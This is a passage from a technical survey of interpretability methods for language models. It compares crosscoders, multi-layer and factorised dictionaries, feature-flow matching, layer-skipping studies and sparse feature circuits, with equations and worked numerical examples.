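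Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a modern SAE in the same way. Their multi-layer SAE uses each layer's activation as a separate training example, so all layers share one encoder and one decoder. Because the residual stream carries forward what each layer adds to it, they expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

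Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on any single token a feature was usually active at only one. Lawson and colleagues measured the variance of the layer number at which a feature is active. The variance within a single token was about 1% to 10% of the feature's variance over all tokens. The same feature might therefore be active at layer 3 for one word and at layer 9 for another.

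This could be explained by a concept's direction rotating from layer to layer. The concept would soon move away from a fixed dictionary direction, and a different feature would become active instead. Lawson and colleagues tested the idea with tuned lenses, which are learned linear maps that translate each layer's activations into something closer to the last layer's coordinates. The translation made features somewhat more persistent on single tokens but didn't change the overall pattern. That result doesn't rule out rotation, because tuned lenses are trained to predict the model's output from each layer, not to align individual features.

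A shared dictionary can also end up using almost only one layer. In the RouteSAE design, a learned router picks one layer for each token. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when RouteSAE was trained on layers 3 to 11 of a small Llama model, the router picked the same layer 99.4% of the time.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder drops the fixed direction. Write $h_\ell$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ on one token. The crosscoder reads all the layers, adds up what it finds, and produces a single list of feature activations $z$. From that list it rebuilds every layer:

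$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}h_\ell+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat h_\ell=W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}z+b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell\lVert h_\ell-\hat h_\ell\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\sum_\ell\lVert d^{\ell}_i\rVert,$$

where $d^\ell_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$. The first term is the reconstruction error over all layers. The second charges each feature for its activation times the total length of its decoder vectors.

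The French feature from earlier lies along (1, 0) after layer 1 and (0.6, 0.8) after layer 2, so a token with French at strength 2 has the activations (2, 0) and (1.2, 1.6). A crosscoder can represent this with one feature whose decoder vectors are those two directions. If its encoder vectors are (0.5, 0) at layer 1 and (0.3, 0.4) at layer 2, each layer contributes 1 to the feature's activation, for a total of 2, and the decoder reconstructs both activations exactly. Lindsey and colleagues found it important to allow a different direction at each layer, because most of their features changed direction substantially across layers.

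The sparsity penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, but it could instead use the length of one long vector made by joining them. For a feature with a decoder vector of length 1 at one layer and 0.1 at another, the sum is 1.1, while the length of the combined vector is $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}\approx1.005$, so the combined version barely penalizes the extra layer. The sum does more to keep features out of layers where they contribute little. It also makes a crosscoder's loss comparable with that of separate SAEs, because a feature of length 1 at three layers is penalized as much as three SAE features. The combined version gives a better balance of error and sparsity over the whole model, so Lindsey and colleagues recommend it where layer-specific features and comparisons with SAEs don't matter.

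A crosscoder shares one list of features across all layers, so each feature has a single activation per token and can't switch on at one layer and off at another. A feature's decoder vectors differ in length between layers, but the ratios between those lengths are the same on every token. If a concept appears at layer 3 in easy sentences and at layer 9 in hard ones, one crosscoder feature can't represent both cases accurately. Lawson and colleagues began with a similar design, which stacked all layers into one long vector, and abandoned it partly because of this limitation. They also doubted that one set of features suits all depths, because the early layers mostly represent the token and its position, while later ones can represent complex properties of the surrounding text.

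Crosscoders differ in which layers a feature may read and write:

| Variant | A feature reads from | A feature writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | all layers |
| Weakly causal | the stream at one layer | the stream at that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | the stream at one layer | the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |

In an acausal crosscoder, a feature's contribution to the reconstruction of layer 3 may depend on activations at layer 15. Barez and colleagues consider this version useful for post-hoc analysis of how features relate. But the model computes layer 3 before layer 15, so an acausal feature can't serve as a step in an account of the computation. The causal variants follow the order of the layers, and the strictly causal one is the cross-layer transcoder used in later circuit work. It can't represent what attention computes, so researchers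 must handle attention separately.

### Fewer features for more compute

Lindsey and colleagues compared an acausal crosscoder with separate SAEs on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for every layer, so training one with $F$ features takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with $F$ features each, or $18F$ features in total. Each crosscoder feature must therefore be much more useful than an SAE feature to justify the computation.

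With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than the per-layer SAEs. It could use one feature for a concept that the SAEs had to learn separately at every layer, which left more features for other concepts. But the SAEs did better for the same amount of computation, and at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much to reach the same loss.

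The crosscoder's largest advantage was in describing the whole model at once. Lindsey and colleagues added up the active features of all 18 SAEs, so a concept that persists through every layer counted 18 times for the SAEs and once for the crosscoder. By this measure, the crosscoder used far fewer active features at the same reconstruction error.

Researchers could in principle get the same economy by clustering the SAE features that are active on the same tokens, but the randomness of SAE training makes this difficult, as the 42% overlap Paulo and Belrose found between two runs on the same layer suggests. A crosscoder does the clustering during training, which removes the mismatch between layers, though two crosscoders trained from different seeds might still learn different features.

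Attempts to keep the benefits with less computation had limited success. Lindsey and colleagues gave each feature a window of neighbouring layers and varied its width from one layer to all 18. The loss improved steadily as the window grew, so no narrow window gave most of the benefit. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full one that took the same computation to train. Weakly causal crosscoders used computation slightly more efficiently than acausal ones and slightly less efficiently than SAEs, but they needed three to four times as many features as acausal ones to perform equally well. Faster code for sparse decoders might change that ranking, since most of the crosscoders' computation is in the decoder.

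Lindsey and colleagues presented these results as preliminary, like those shared in a talk at a lab meeting. Their impression that crosscoder features are about as readable as SAE features was anecdotal. To check whether features span layers, they plotted the decoder vector lengths of 50 random features at each layer. For most features, the vector was longest at one layer and shorter on either side, but the decline was often so gradual that the length was still substantial at most or all layers.

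### Writing to eight layers, reading from two

The lengths of a feature's decoder vectors show which layers it writes to, but not which layers it reads from, and the training loss doesn't require these to be the same. For example, the French feature could read along (1, 0) at layer 1 and read nothing from layer 2. Its activation would still be 2 and its reconstruction would still be perfect. Its penalty would also be the same, because the penalty depends only on the activation and the decoder vectors.

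Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured reading and writing separately. For writing, let $N_\ell$ be the length of a feature's decoder vector at layer $\ell$. For reading, they replace one layer's input to the crosscoder with zeros, leave the other layers alone, and record how much the feature's activation changes as a fraction of its original value. Let $S_\ell$ be the average of that fraction over many tokens. The two measures are

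$$\text{norm coherence}=\frac{\sum_\ell N_\ell}{\max_\ell N_\ell},\qquad \text{functional coherence}=\frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}.$$

Both equal 1 if a single layer accounts for everything, and both equal the number of layers if all layers count equally. Here is an invented feature in a crosscoder for eight layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
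| Decoder length $N_\ell$ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Change in activation $S_\ell$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The feature's norm coherence is 7.1/1.0 = 7.1, and its functional coherence is 1.00/0.50 = 2. Its decoder vectors span the whole stack, but half of its activation comes from layer 3.

Real crosscoders look much like this. In a standard crosscoder for eight layers of Pythia 410M, the average norm coherence was above 7 and the average functional coherence was about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that one or two layers effectively drive each feature. That reading is loose, because a functional coherence of 2 can also mean that one layer supplies half and the other seven share the rest, as the invented feature shows. Either way, plots of decoder lengths can't establish that a feature draws on many layers.

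How much low functional coherence matters depends on what the crosscoder is used for. A weakly causal crosscoder reads from one layer by design, so its functional coherence is exactly 1, yet Lindsey and colleagues considered it promising for tracing circuits. If a concept persists in the residual stream, reading it at one layer may be enough to know that it is present at all of them, and the decoder vectors still show its direction at each. Low functional coherence is a bigger problem for the claim that crosscoders detect cross-layer superposition. If two layers each build half of a feature, it should be clearest in the sum of their contributions, and a crosscoder that reads only one of the layers will miss part of the evidence. But the residual stream at the later layer already contains that sum, so this argument is stronger for crosscoders trained on separate MLP outputs.

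Demou and colleagues found further evidence that standard crosscoders learn poor features. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on eight middle layers of each of four models, with an average of 64 features active per token. They then tested the dictionaries by sparse probing, which means picking the one feature that best separates the classes in a task and scoring it on new examples. The six classification tasks included identifying a profession from a biography and the language of a parliamentary speech. The standard crosscoder scored 14 to 18 points below the SAEs on three models and slightly above them on GPT-2.

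The crosscoder also had the highest reconstruction error on every model, about twice that of the SAEs on Gemma 2. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 results, because the two comparisons hold different things equal. Demou and colleagues gave the SAEs the same settings as the crosscoder, so each layer's SAE apparently had as many features as the crosscoder had for all eight layers. Judging by the 2024 experiment, SAEs with that many features should have a lower loss than the crosscoder. The poor probing scores are a new finding, because Lindsey and colleagues hadn't tested what individual features detect.

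### Factorised weights and masked layers

Demou and colleagues trace the problem to the weights and the training loss. A standard crosscoder learns its encoder and decoder weights independently at each layer, so nothing ties a feature's direction at layer 10 to its direction at layer 11. The loss sums the errors from each layer and doesn't reward features that read from several layers. Their alternative, the factorised masked crosscoder (fmxcoder), changes both the weights and the loss.

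Factorising the weights makes all features share a common set of layer patterns. For GPT-2, a standard encoder has one free number for each combination of 768 stream dimensions, 16,384 features and eight layers, or about 101 million. In the simpler of two versions, the fmxcoder computes each of these numbers from three smaller tables:

$$E_{j,i,\ell}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}A_{jr}\,B_{ir}\,C_{\ell r}$$

Here $j$ is the stream dimension, $i$ the feature and $\ell$ the layer. The directions of every feature combine the same $R$ patterns over layers, stored in $C$, and features differ only in their coefficients in $B$. The main experiments use a more flexible version, the tensor ring, in which each dimension, feature and layer has its own small matrix, and each weight is the trace of the product of the three corresponding matrices. For GPT-2, the eight layer matrices contain 1,000 numbers in total, and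 all 16,384 features depend on them. The feature matrices contain nearly all the other parameters and bring the encoder back to about 101 million, so the comparison with the standard crosscoder is between models of equal size.

Randomly masking layers during training discourages features that read from only one layer. For each token, each layer's input has an independent 5% chance of being set to zero, so with eight layers, about a third of tokens lose at least one. The crosscoder must still rebuild all eight layers from what remains. A feature that reads from several layers can still activate when one is masked, but a feature that reads only from the masked layer cannot, even if the reconstruction needs it.

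The table gives the average F1 score over the six probing tasks. It also gives the number of features that GPT-4o-mini classified as meaningful concepts rather than surface patterns such as digits or punctuation.

| Model | F1: SAE | F1: standard crosscoder | F1: factorised | F1: factorised and masked | Concepts: standard crosscoder | Concepts: factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
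| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 160 | 2,045 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 128 | 1,324 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 399 | 1,195 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 405 | 3,319 |

Factorised crosscoders did better than both the standard ones and the SAEs on every model. Their reconstruction error was 25% to 50% lower than the standard crosscoder's, which put it at or below the SAEs' level on three models, though not on Gemma 2. Factorising and masking together produced 3 to 13 times as many concept features. There is no such count for the SAEs, so we can't tell from the table which method finds the most concepts. Surface patterns were still more common than concepts on all four models.

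On Pythia 410M, functional coherence rose to about 4 only when Demou and colleagues combined factorising with masking. It stayed near 2 when they only factorised the crosscoder or only masked a standard one. They suggest that masking can adjust a feature only at layers where the feature is already present, unless shared factors spread the change to other layers. Some of the gain is to be expected, because the training noise and the test both zero a layer.

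In the masked Gemma 2 crosscoder, the features with the highest functional coherence, around 7, detect verbs of advocacy, words of regret and disgust, and US states and cities. Features that score 1.0 detect digits, closing brackets and fragments of words. The two groups differ little in norm coherence. The contrast in what they detect fits the idea that features which combine many layers are more meaningful. But these examples come from the two extremes of the range, and one layer may be enough to detect a digit.

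The probing scores weaken that idea. The best scores came from the factorised crosscoders without masking, whose functional coherence was as low as the standard crosscoder's. Adding the mask doubled coherence but lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. On Pythia 410M, raising the chance of masking from zero to 10% raised coherence from about 2 to 4 and lowered F1 by up to 14 points, while reconstruction error barely changed. With the simpler factorisation and a 5% mask, the crosscoder scored within about a point of the SAEs on three of the four models. The better probing results therefore seem to come from the shared weights, and reading from more layers makes them worse. For detecting a known concept, the crosscoder without masking is the better choice.

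Demou and colleagues also report the optimal transport distance between a feature's activations on positive and negative examples. On Gemma 2, this distance was about 1,000 times as large for the unmasked factorised crosscoder as for the standard one. Some of the difference may reflect the scale of the activations, because the training didn't fix the length of the decoder vectors. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder vectors doubles the distance without changing the reconstruction.

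The study tests four models but covers only eight neighbouring layers in the middle of each, where activations change little from one layer to the next and reading several layers benefits a feature least. Each main result comes from a single training run, with one dictionary size and one method of enforcing sparsity. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is also unreliable in borderline cases, for example when words share a grammatical role as well as a meaning.

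### Mixed results elsewhere

Other comparisons disagree on how good standard crosscoders are. Zeng and colleagues trained one on nine layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and found that only 8.8% of its 16,384 features were ever active on the evaluation text, compared with 97.0% for an SAE that keeps a fixed number of active features. A language model rated 100 features from each on how consistent their activating examples were, on a scale of 1 to 5. The crosscoder averaged 4.16 and the SAE 4.15. The crosscoder's active features were therefore as readable as the SAE's, but there were about a tenth as many. Training methods probably account for part of the gap, since only 29.0% of features were active in an older type of SAE in the same experiment, and all the dictionaries were trained on only 100 million tokens.

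*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* is more favourable to crosscoders. It compares methods on eight models, with five random seeds each. In one test, the researchers steered each model towards truthful answers by changing feature activations at all layers. They set the steering strength so that every method disturbed the model's output equally. Crosscoders beat ordinary SAEs on all eight models. On Gemma 2, they raised accuracy on a multiple-choice truthfulness test by 0.455, compared with 0.331 for the SAEs.

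This kind of steering uses many features together, so it can succeed even if few individual features match a human category, whereas sparse probing requires such matches. The gain also doesn't depend on spanning layers, since end-to-end SAEs, which each cover a single layer but learn to preserve the model's final output, beat crosscoders at this task on seven of the eight models.

The same experiments tested a stricter form of sharing, in which all layers used a single encoder but each had its own decoder, so each feature was read along the same direction at every layer. This variant did worse than separate SAEs, both at steering and in how clearly each feature connected to a few features at the next layer. Crosscoders did better than SAEs on both. These results support letting a feature's reading direction change with depth, which the dictionaries of Yun and Lawson did not allow.

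Even good features leave much of the computation unexplained. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines an acausal crosscoder trained at 17 points in a small model that writes children's stories. At a typical MLP neuron, the most influential feature supplied only 30% of the total influence. Keeping just that feature at each neuron of a middle layer preserved about 10% of the performance the crosscoder had with all its features. A neuron's output therefore depends on how several features combine, and the crosscoder's list of active features doesn't describe this.

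Adding a penalty for such combinations during training raised the retained share to 63%. With all features in place, the standard version's reconstructions preserved over 90% of what the MLP contributes to the model's performance at the first layer, but only 13% at the last. The dictionary had just 1,536 features for a 768-dimensional stream, which may explain some of that loss.

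## Where in the network is a concept rewritten rather than carried along?

A crosscoder identifies a feature across layers by the inputs that activate it and lets the feature's direction change from layer to layer. Its decoder vectors therefore show how the model's representation of the same inputs changes with depth, which makes crosscoders a good starting point for finding the layers where a model rewrites a concept.

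### Length and direction along the stack

Most of the crosscoder features that Lindsey and colleagues plotted peak at one layer and fade on either side, but a feature that fades after its peak may still be intact while the rest of the residual stream grows. The researchers rescaled every layer's activations to a common size before training, so the length of a decoder vector measures the feature's share of a layer's activity. The stream tends to grow with depth, and Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. If the stream doubles in length over eight layers and the model leaves a feature alone, the feature's decoder vector halves.

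The rise before the peak is ambiguous too, since joint construction and later amplification look alike.

How much a feature's decoder direction changes across layers varies from feature to feature. Some features keep nearly the same direction across the layers where their decoder vectors are long. In others the direction drifts about as fast as the length declines, and a few persist through the whole model while their direction changes rapidly. In a random sample of 36 features, most directions were much more stable than chance would produce, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the decoder vectors stayed long. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the residual connections aren't just relaying these features. Some layer must write to the residual stream for the direction to change, but what it writes need not be about that concept.

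### A turn that all concepts share

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured how much of the drift is common to all concepts. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models of GPT-2's size, five of which were usable, and fitted one rotation to each pair of neighbouring layers. The fit used about 250,000 activation vectors from ordinary text and no information about concepts. The rotation still predicted how the concept directions moved to the next layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they did not change. The average turn was about 29° per layer, which is a cosine of 0.87 between neighbouring layers.

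On these figures, the shared rotation explains about 17 of the 24 percentage points of change. The other 7 points could be changes to particular concepts, or noise. This suggests improving the same-direction test by applying the shared rotation to the earlier direction before comparing it with the later one. A feature whose directions then match has moved along with everything else, while one whose directions still differ may have been rewritten.

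A concept's direction can also change a lot while the information remains intact. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared the same layers of a model before and after reinforcement learning. After training, classifiers could still distinguish the classes almost perfectly, although the direction separating them had changed substantially.

### Before and after one MLP

To see what a single MLP does to features, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on two places, the stream just before the MLP and the MLP's output. Its encoder reads only the stream before the MLP, while its decoder rebuilds both. Each feature therefore has two decoder vectors, and their relative lengths show where the feature matters. The features fell into three clear groups:

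- **Before only:** the feature is in the stream, but the MLP writes nothing along with it.
- **Shared:** the feature is in the stream and also in what the MLP writes.
- **After only:** the feature appears in the MLP's output but not in the stream before it, so the MLP seems to have computed it.

Because the encoder reads only the earlier stream, one can calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a newly computed one. The contribution is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the new feature's encoder direction. The researchers used this calculation to trace the uniqueness feature back to features for particular words, each active only in certain contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw specific instances feed a more general concept in this way, though they call the evidence anecdotal. The general feature fails both the same-inputs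 test and the same-direction test against each of its sources, so it is a reasonable example of a new concept.

In the shared group, where features have 30% to 70% of their decoder length on the output side, the input and output directions were positively related on average, but only weakly, and the relation varied a lot between features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore think that MLPs relay many features along a new direction. These features all pass the same-inputs test for being a single concept, but many fail the same-direction test.

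An MLP can turn a concept's direction without removing anything. Suppose French is represented by the vector (1, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 0.5) whenever French is present. The result, (1, 0.5), is about 27° from the old direction, roughly the turn per layer that Oskin measured. A detector that reads along (1, 0) still returns 1. The detector can therefore keep working after the concept's direction has moved, as long as the layers in between didn't remove the old component or write anything else along that direction.

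### Groups that the training penalty can create

The sharp division into three groups may be partly due to the crosscoder's loss. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a similar division when they trained a crosscoder on two versions of Gemma 2, from before and after chat training. Many features appeared to exist only in the chat version, but most of these were artifacts. The two mechanisms that produced them could also operate on the two sides of an MLP.

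The first mechanism is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and truly contributes a vector of length $c$ at one of the two places. The crosscoder chooses a decoder length $n$ that minimises the error plus the penalty:

$$(c-n)^2+\lambda n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\max(0,\;c-\lambda/2).$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, a feature of true length 0.2 before the MLP and 1.0 after it gets decoder lengths of 0 and 0.75, so it seems to be newly computed even though a fifth of it was already there. In a crosscoder for many layers, the same effect would set the small decoder lengths at the ends of a feature's profile to zero, making the feature seem to start or stop abruptly.

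The other mechanism, decoupling, splits one concept into two features. A shared feature with activation 1 and a decoder vector of length 1 on each side has a penalty of 2. Two separate features, one for each side, have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 and rebuild the activations equally well. The loss is therefore the same whether the dictionary represents the concept as one feature relayed along a new direction or as one feature that ends and another that begins.

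Minder and colleagues detect both problems by taking a feature that supposedly exists in only one model and testing how well a rescaled copy of it explains the other model's activations. If the copy explains part of the reconstruction error there, the penalty has shrunk the feature away. If it explains part of the reconstruction, other features are representing the same content. They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch instead of penalizing their size. Representing the same content with two features then uses up two of those activations instead of one, and both problems nearly disappeared. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses BatchTopK for this reason.

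Lindsey and colleagues used the older penalty throughout, so some of the features they found only after the MLP may be relayed. This is less of a concern for the uniqueness feature, because its inputs visibly differ from it. The sizes of the three groups are much less certain, and repeating the experiment with BatchTopK and the rescaling check would be a straightforward way to check them.

### Which component a feature came from

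A crosscoder around one MLP doesn't include attention. The method in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* covers both, because it scores a feature's closest match by cosine in the earlier stream, the attention output and the MLP output. High and low scores suggest an origin:

| Best match in the earlier stream | Best match in MLP or attention output | Suggested origin |
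|---|---|---|
| high | low | carried over |
| high | high | carried over and modified |
| low | high | newly written by that block |
| low | low | unexplained |

The threshold for a high cosine similarity differs from layer to layer, and borderline cases are open to interpretation. In the particle physics graph, a layer 7 feature has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with its closest match in the earlier residual stream, a feature about dark matter. The table suggests that the layer 7 feature is new, but the researchers consider it an existing feature that the MLP modified.

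The method also has the same weakness as the same-direction test. If a layer rotated the direction for French from (1, 0) to (0, 1), it would add (−1, 1). The later feature would then have a cosine of 0 with the earlier stream and 0.71 with the layer's output. Feature Flow would classify it as new, even though it is active on the same tokens as the earlier feature and just as strongly.

The researchers checked the scores against activity on tokens sampled from web pages, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code. For every active feature in the stream, they recorded which of its three matches were active on the same token. This adds a partial same-inputs test, since it requires matched features to be active together but not equally strongly. The scores and the activity agreed fairly well. Features that were active with their MLP match, but not with their match in the earlier stream,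 tended to have high MLP scores and low stream scores.

The results for Gemma 2's 26 layers fall roughly into three ranges. In layers 0 to 5, many features have no active match. Layers 6 to 15 are fairly stable. From layer 16 on, a growing share of features come from the earlier stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer come from the MLP alone, which suggests that late layers create fewer new concepts.

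The early range is the least trustworthy. Features "from nowhere" are the largest group across the whole model, and the researchers say some of these may be matching errors. SAE Match also did badly in the early layers, but it used dictionaries from the same collection, so uneven L0 could have made both methods miss matches there.

The three ranges appeared again in Llama 3.1 8B, at layers 0–8, 9–16 and 17–31. Its SAEs were trained with a fixed number of active features per token, which makes uneven sparsity a less likely explanation. Attention matches were much more common in Llama than in Gemma. The researchers suspect that they hadn't trained their own attention SAEs for Gemma well enough, so Gemma's apparent lack of features from attention is probably an artifact.

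### Stages of inference

Layers at different depths do different work, and this can be seen without dictionaries. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers. This is a same-effect test applied to whole layers, with the next-token prediction as the effect. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Changing the first layer severely damaged the predictions, and some models were also sensitive to changes in the last layers, but changes to the middle layers had much less effect.

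Swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. If layer 11 depended heavily on what layer 10 computed, running layer 11 first should damage the result, so this suggests that neighbouring middle layers often work in parallel, as one would expect if several layers each contribute part of the same feature. But these results are averages over random text, and a computation that matters in one prompt out of ten thousand could break without affecting them.

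Lad and colleagues combine these results with other measurements to propose four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** Early attention heads look mostly at nearby tokens and join the pieces of words and names.
2. **Feature engineering.** The model builds concepts that depend on context. Classifiers that judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences become more accurate up to the middle layers and less accurate afterwards.
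3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, neurons that promote particular next tokens become common. They are densest at about 85% of the model's depth.
4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them and narrow the prediction.

The boundaries between stages are approximate, and stages can overlap within a layer. Some of the evidence for the stages comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same inputs are similar to one another in both of the layers being compared. CKA shows blocks of layers with much the same structure. Rotating a whole layer doesn't change its CKA score, so the directions that represent concepts can rotate steadily within a block without affecting the score. The block structure is therefore compatible with the drift of crosscoder directions.

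Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on mathematical word problems and found an abrupt change near the middle of the network. They compared the vector that each layer adds with the stream it adds to. A positive cosine between the two suggests that the layer strengthens what is there, a negative one that it erases, and a cosine near zero that it writes something new. After a short stretch of strengthening near the start, the layers mostly erased until the middle and mostly strengthened after it.

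"Erasing" is too strong a word for what happens to a concept. In the earlier example, layer 2 changed the direction for French from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) by adding (−0.4, 0.8). That addition has a cosine of −0.45 with the stream, so it would count as erasure even though French kept its full strength. Csordás and colleagues also note that new features can go undetected when a layer strengthens or erases others at the same time.

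Their layer-skipping experiments are better evidence. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half changed those contributions much less and had almost no effect on the computation at later tokens, though it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. Late layers therefore seem to refine the next-token prediction more or less independently of each other, while earlier layers seem to do most of the building on previous results. This agrees with Feature Flow, which finds fewer new features in the late layers of Gemma and Llama.

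In Oskin's small models, writing the answer in the late layers is also distinct from the gradual rotation of concepts. Over layers 8 to 11, the best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change in the residual stream, whose length grew by a factor of 1.74. The last few MLPs wrote almost all of the final answer. So the model mostly adds its prediction as new content instead of rotating existing concepts until they point at an output word.

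### What interventions add

The information that attention heads copy between tokens is nearly perpendicular to the directions that determine the next word. Oskin also found that rotating this information 10° towards those directions raised the model's prediction error 64 times as much as rotating it 10° in a random direction. When each token kept its own rotated information instead of mixing it with that of other tokens, the ratio fell to 1.05. In this account, attention combines concepts in directions that don't yet affect the output, and late MLPs turn the result into a prediction.

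A layer can represent a concept without using it. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) examined how models represent the size of numbers when comparing them. Late layers still arranged numbers in an orderly way, but changing the activations along the direction for size affected the comparison only when done in early layers. The late layers therefore seem to carry number size along without using it, though the experiment changed only one linear direction and may have missed other forms in which they use it.

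*Geometric Evolution Maps* tracked 17 concepts in 29 models and found that the layer where a concept's direction seems to stop turning is not a special place to intervene. Within the regions where concepts form, their directions turned further than noise can explain, since repeated estimates of one direction would have a cosine of about 0.97. Removing a concept's direction just after such a region reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction, so the directions are causally relevant. But removal at the layer where the turning seems to end worked better than removal at control layers of similar depth in only 53.3% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance.

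### An experiment that separates relaying from recomputing

Suppose a feature for French is active in an MLP's input, and a feature B in the MLP's output is active on the same tokens. The MLP might have copied the French feature to a new direction. B might instead represent "French legal text", if all the French in the sample is legal. Or the MLP might have detected French again from individual words, without using the existing French feature.

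The experiment should edit only the input to this MLP and measure B only in its output, because the residual stream would otherwise carry French past the MLP and confuse the result. Three edits distinguish the three possibilities:

| What B is | Remove French from French legal text | Add French to other text | Add French to legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, relayed | B disappears | B appears | B appears |
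| French legal text, computed | B disappears | no change | B appears |
| French, recomputed from words | no change | no change | no change |

Removing a feature isn't enough to distinguish relaying from computing something new, since B depends on French in both cases. Feature Flow's deactivation test only removes features, so it has this limitation. Feature Flow also found that a feature often stayed on after its active matches were removed, which suggests that cosine matching had missed some of its causes.

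Adding French is more informative, but the added feature has to stay within its natural range. If the MLP computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ from French $a$ and legal text $b$, then French at strength 2 activates B even when $b$ is zero, and a computation that combines both inputs looks like a relay.

A similar edit would resolve the ambiguity about gradual growth. If layer 5 writes 0.6 units of a feature and layer 6 writes another 0.4, we can subtract layer 5's 0.6 from the input to layer 6 and leave everything else alone. Layer 6 will still write 0.4 if the two layers work in parallel, but will write nothing if it only amplifies what it receives. Csordás and colleagues ran this test on whole layers, removing one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer without letting the change spread. The layers that directly build on each other were not always close together, so comparing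 only neighbouring layers can miss some rewriting.

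## How do transcoders and attribution graphs trace a computation from layer to layer?

Editing one feature and measuring another tests only one link. There can be hundreds of millions of possible links between the features of two layers, so researchers need a way to calculate how strongly each feature affects the later ones. For SAE features on either side of an MLP, that strength changes with the input because the MLP is nonlinear.

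The neuron that detects French legal text computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where $a$ represents French and $b$ represents legal text. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0 when $b=0$, but raises it from 0 to 1 when $b=1$. The link from French to French legal text therefore has strength 0 on the first input and 1 on the second. An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own threshold, so the strength of a real link can vary with the input in many more ways.

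Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example of the problem this causes in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose a test on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames, located before an MLP, activates a feature after it. The test can't establish whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature would have no effect on other inputs. Averaging over many inputs gives the link's general effect, but no longer measures how much it matters on any one input.

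### Circuits made from SAE features

One response is to accept the dependence on the input and approximate it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses both SAE features and the part of each activation that the SAE fails to rebuild as the nodes of a circuit. It measures a node's importance by its indirect effect, the change in the model's output when that node alone is set to its value on a different input. For example, the two inputs might be "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the output measured as the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is".

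Running the model once for every node would take too long, so they estimate the indirect effects (IE) of all nodes together. Each estimate multiplies the change in a node's activation $a$ by the slope of the output measure $m$, here the difference in log probabilities:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}=\nabla_a m\,(a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{old}})$$

The estimate is exact if the output changes in a straight line between the two values, which a ReLU can prevent. In the French example, let $b=0.5$ and raise $a$ from 0 to 1. The neuron's output rises from 0 to 0.5, but the neuron is off at $a=0$, so the slope there and the estimate are both zero. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which combine the slopes at ten points between the two values. The neuron is on at five of these points, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is 0.5 and the estimate is correct. They found that using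 a single slope was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

They tested the method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. This comparison favours the features because some of those nodes are SAE errors, each of which is a whole vector that may contain many unidentified features.

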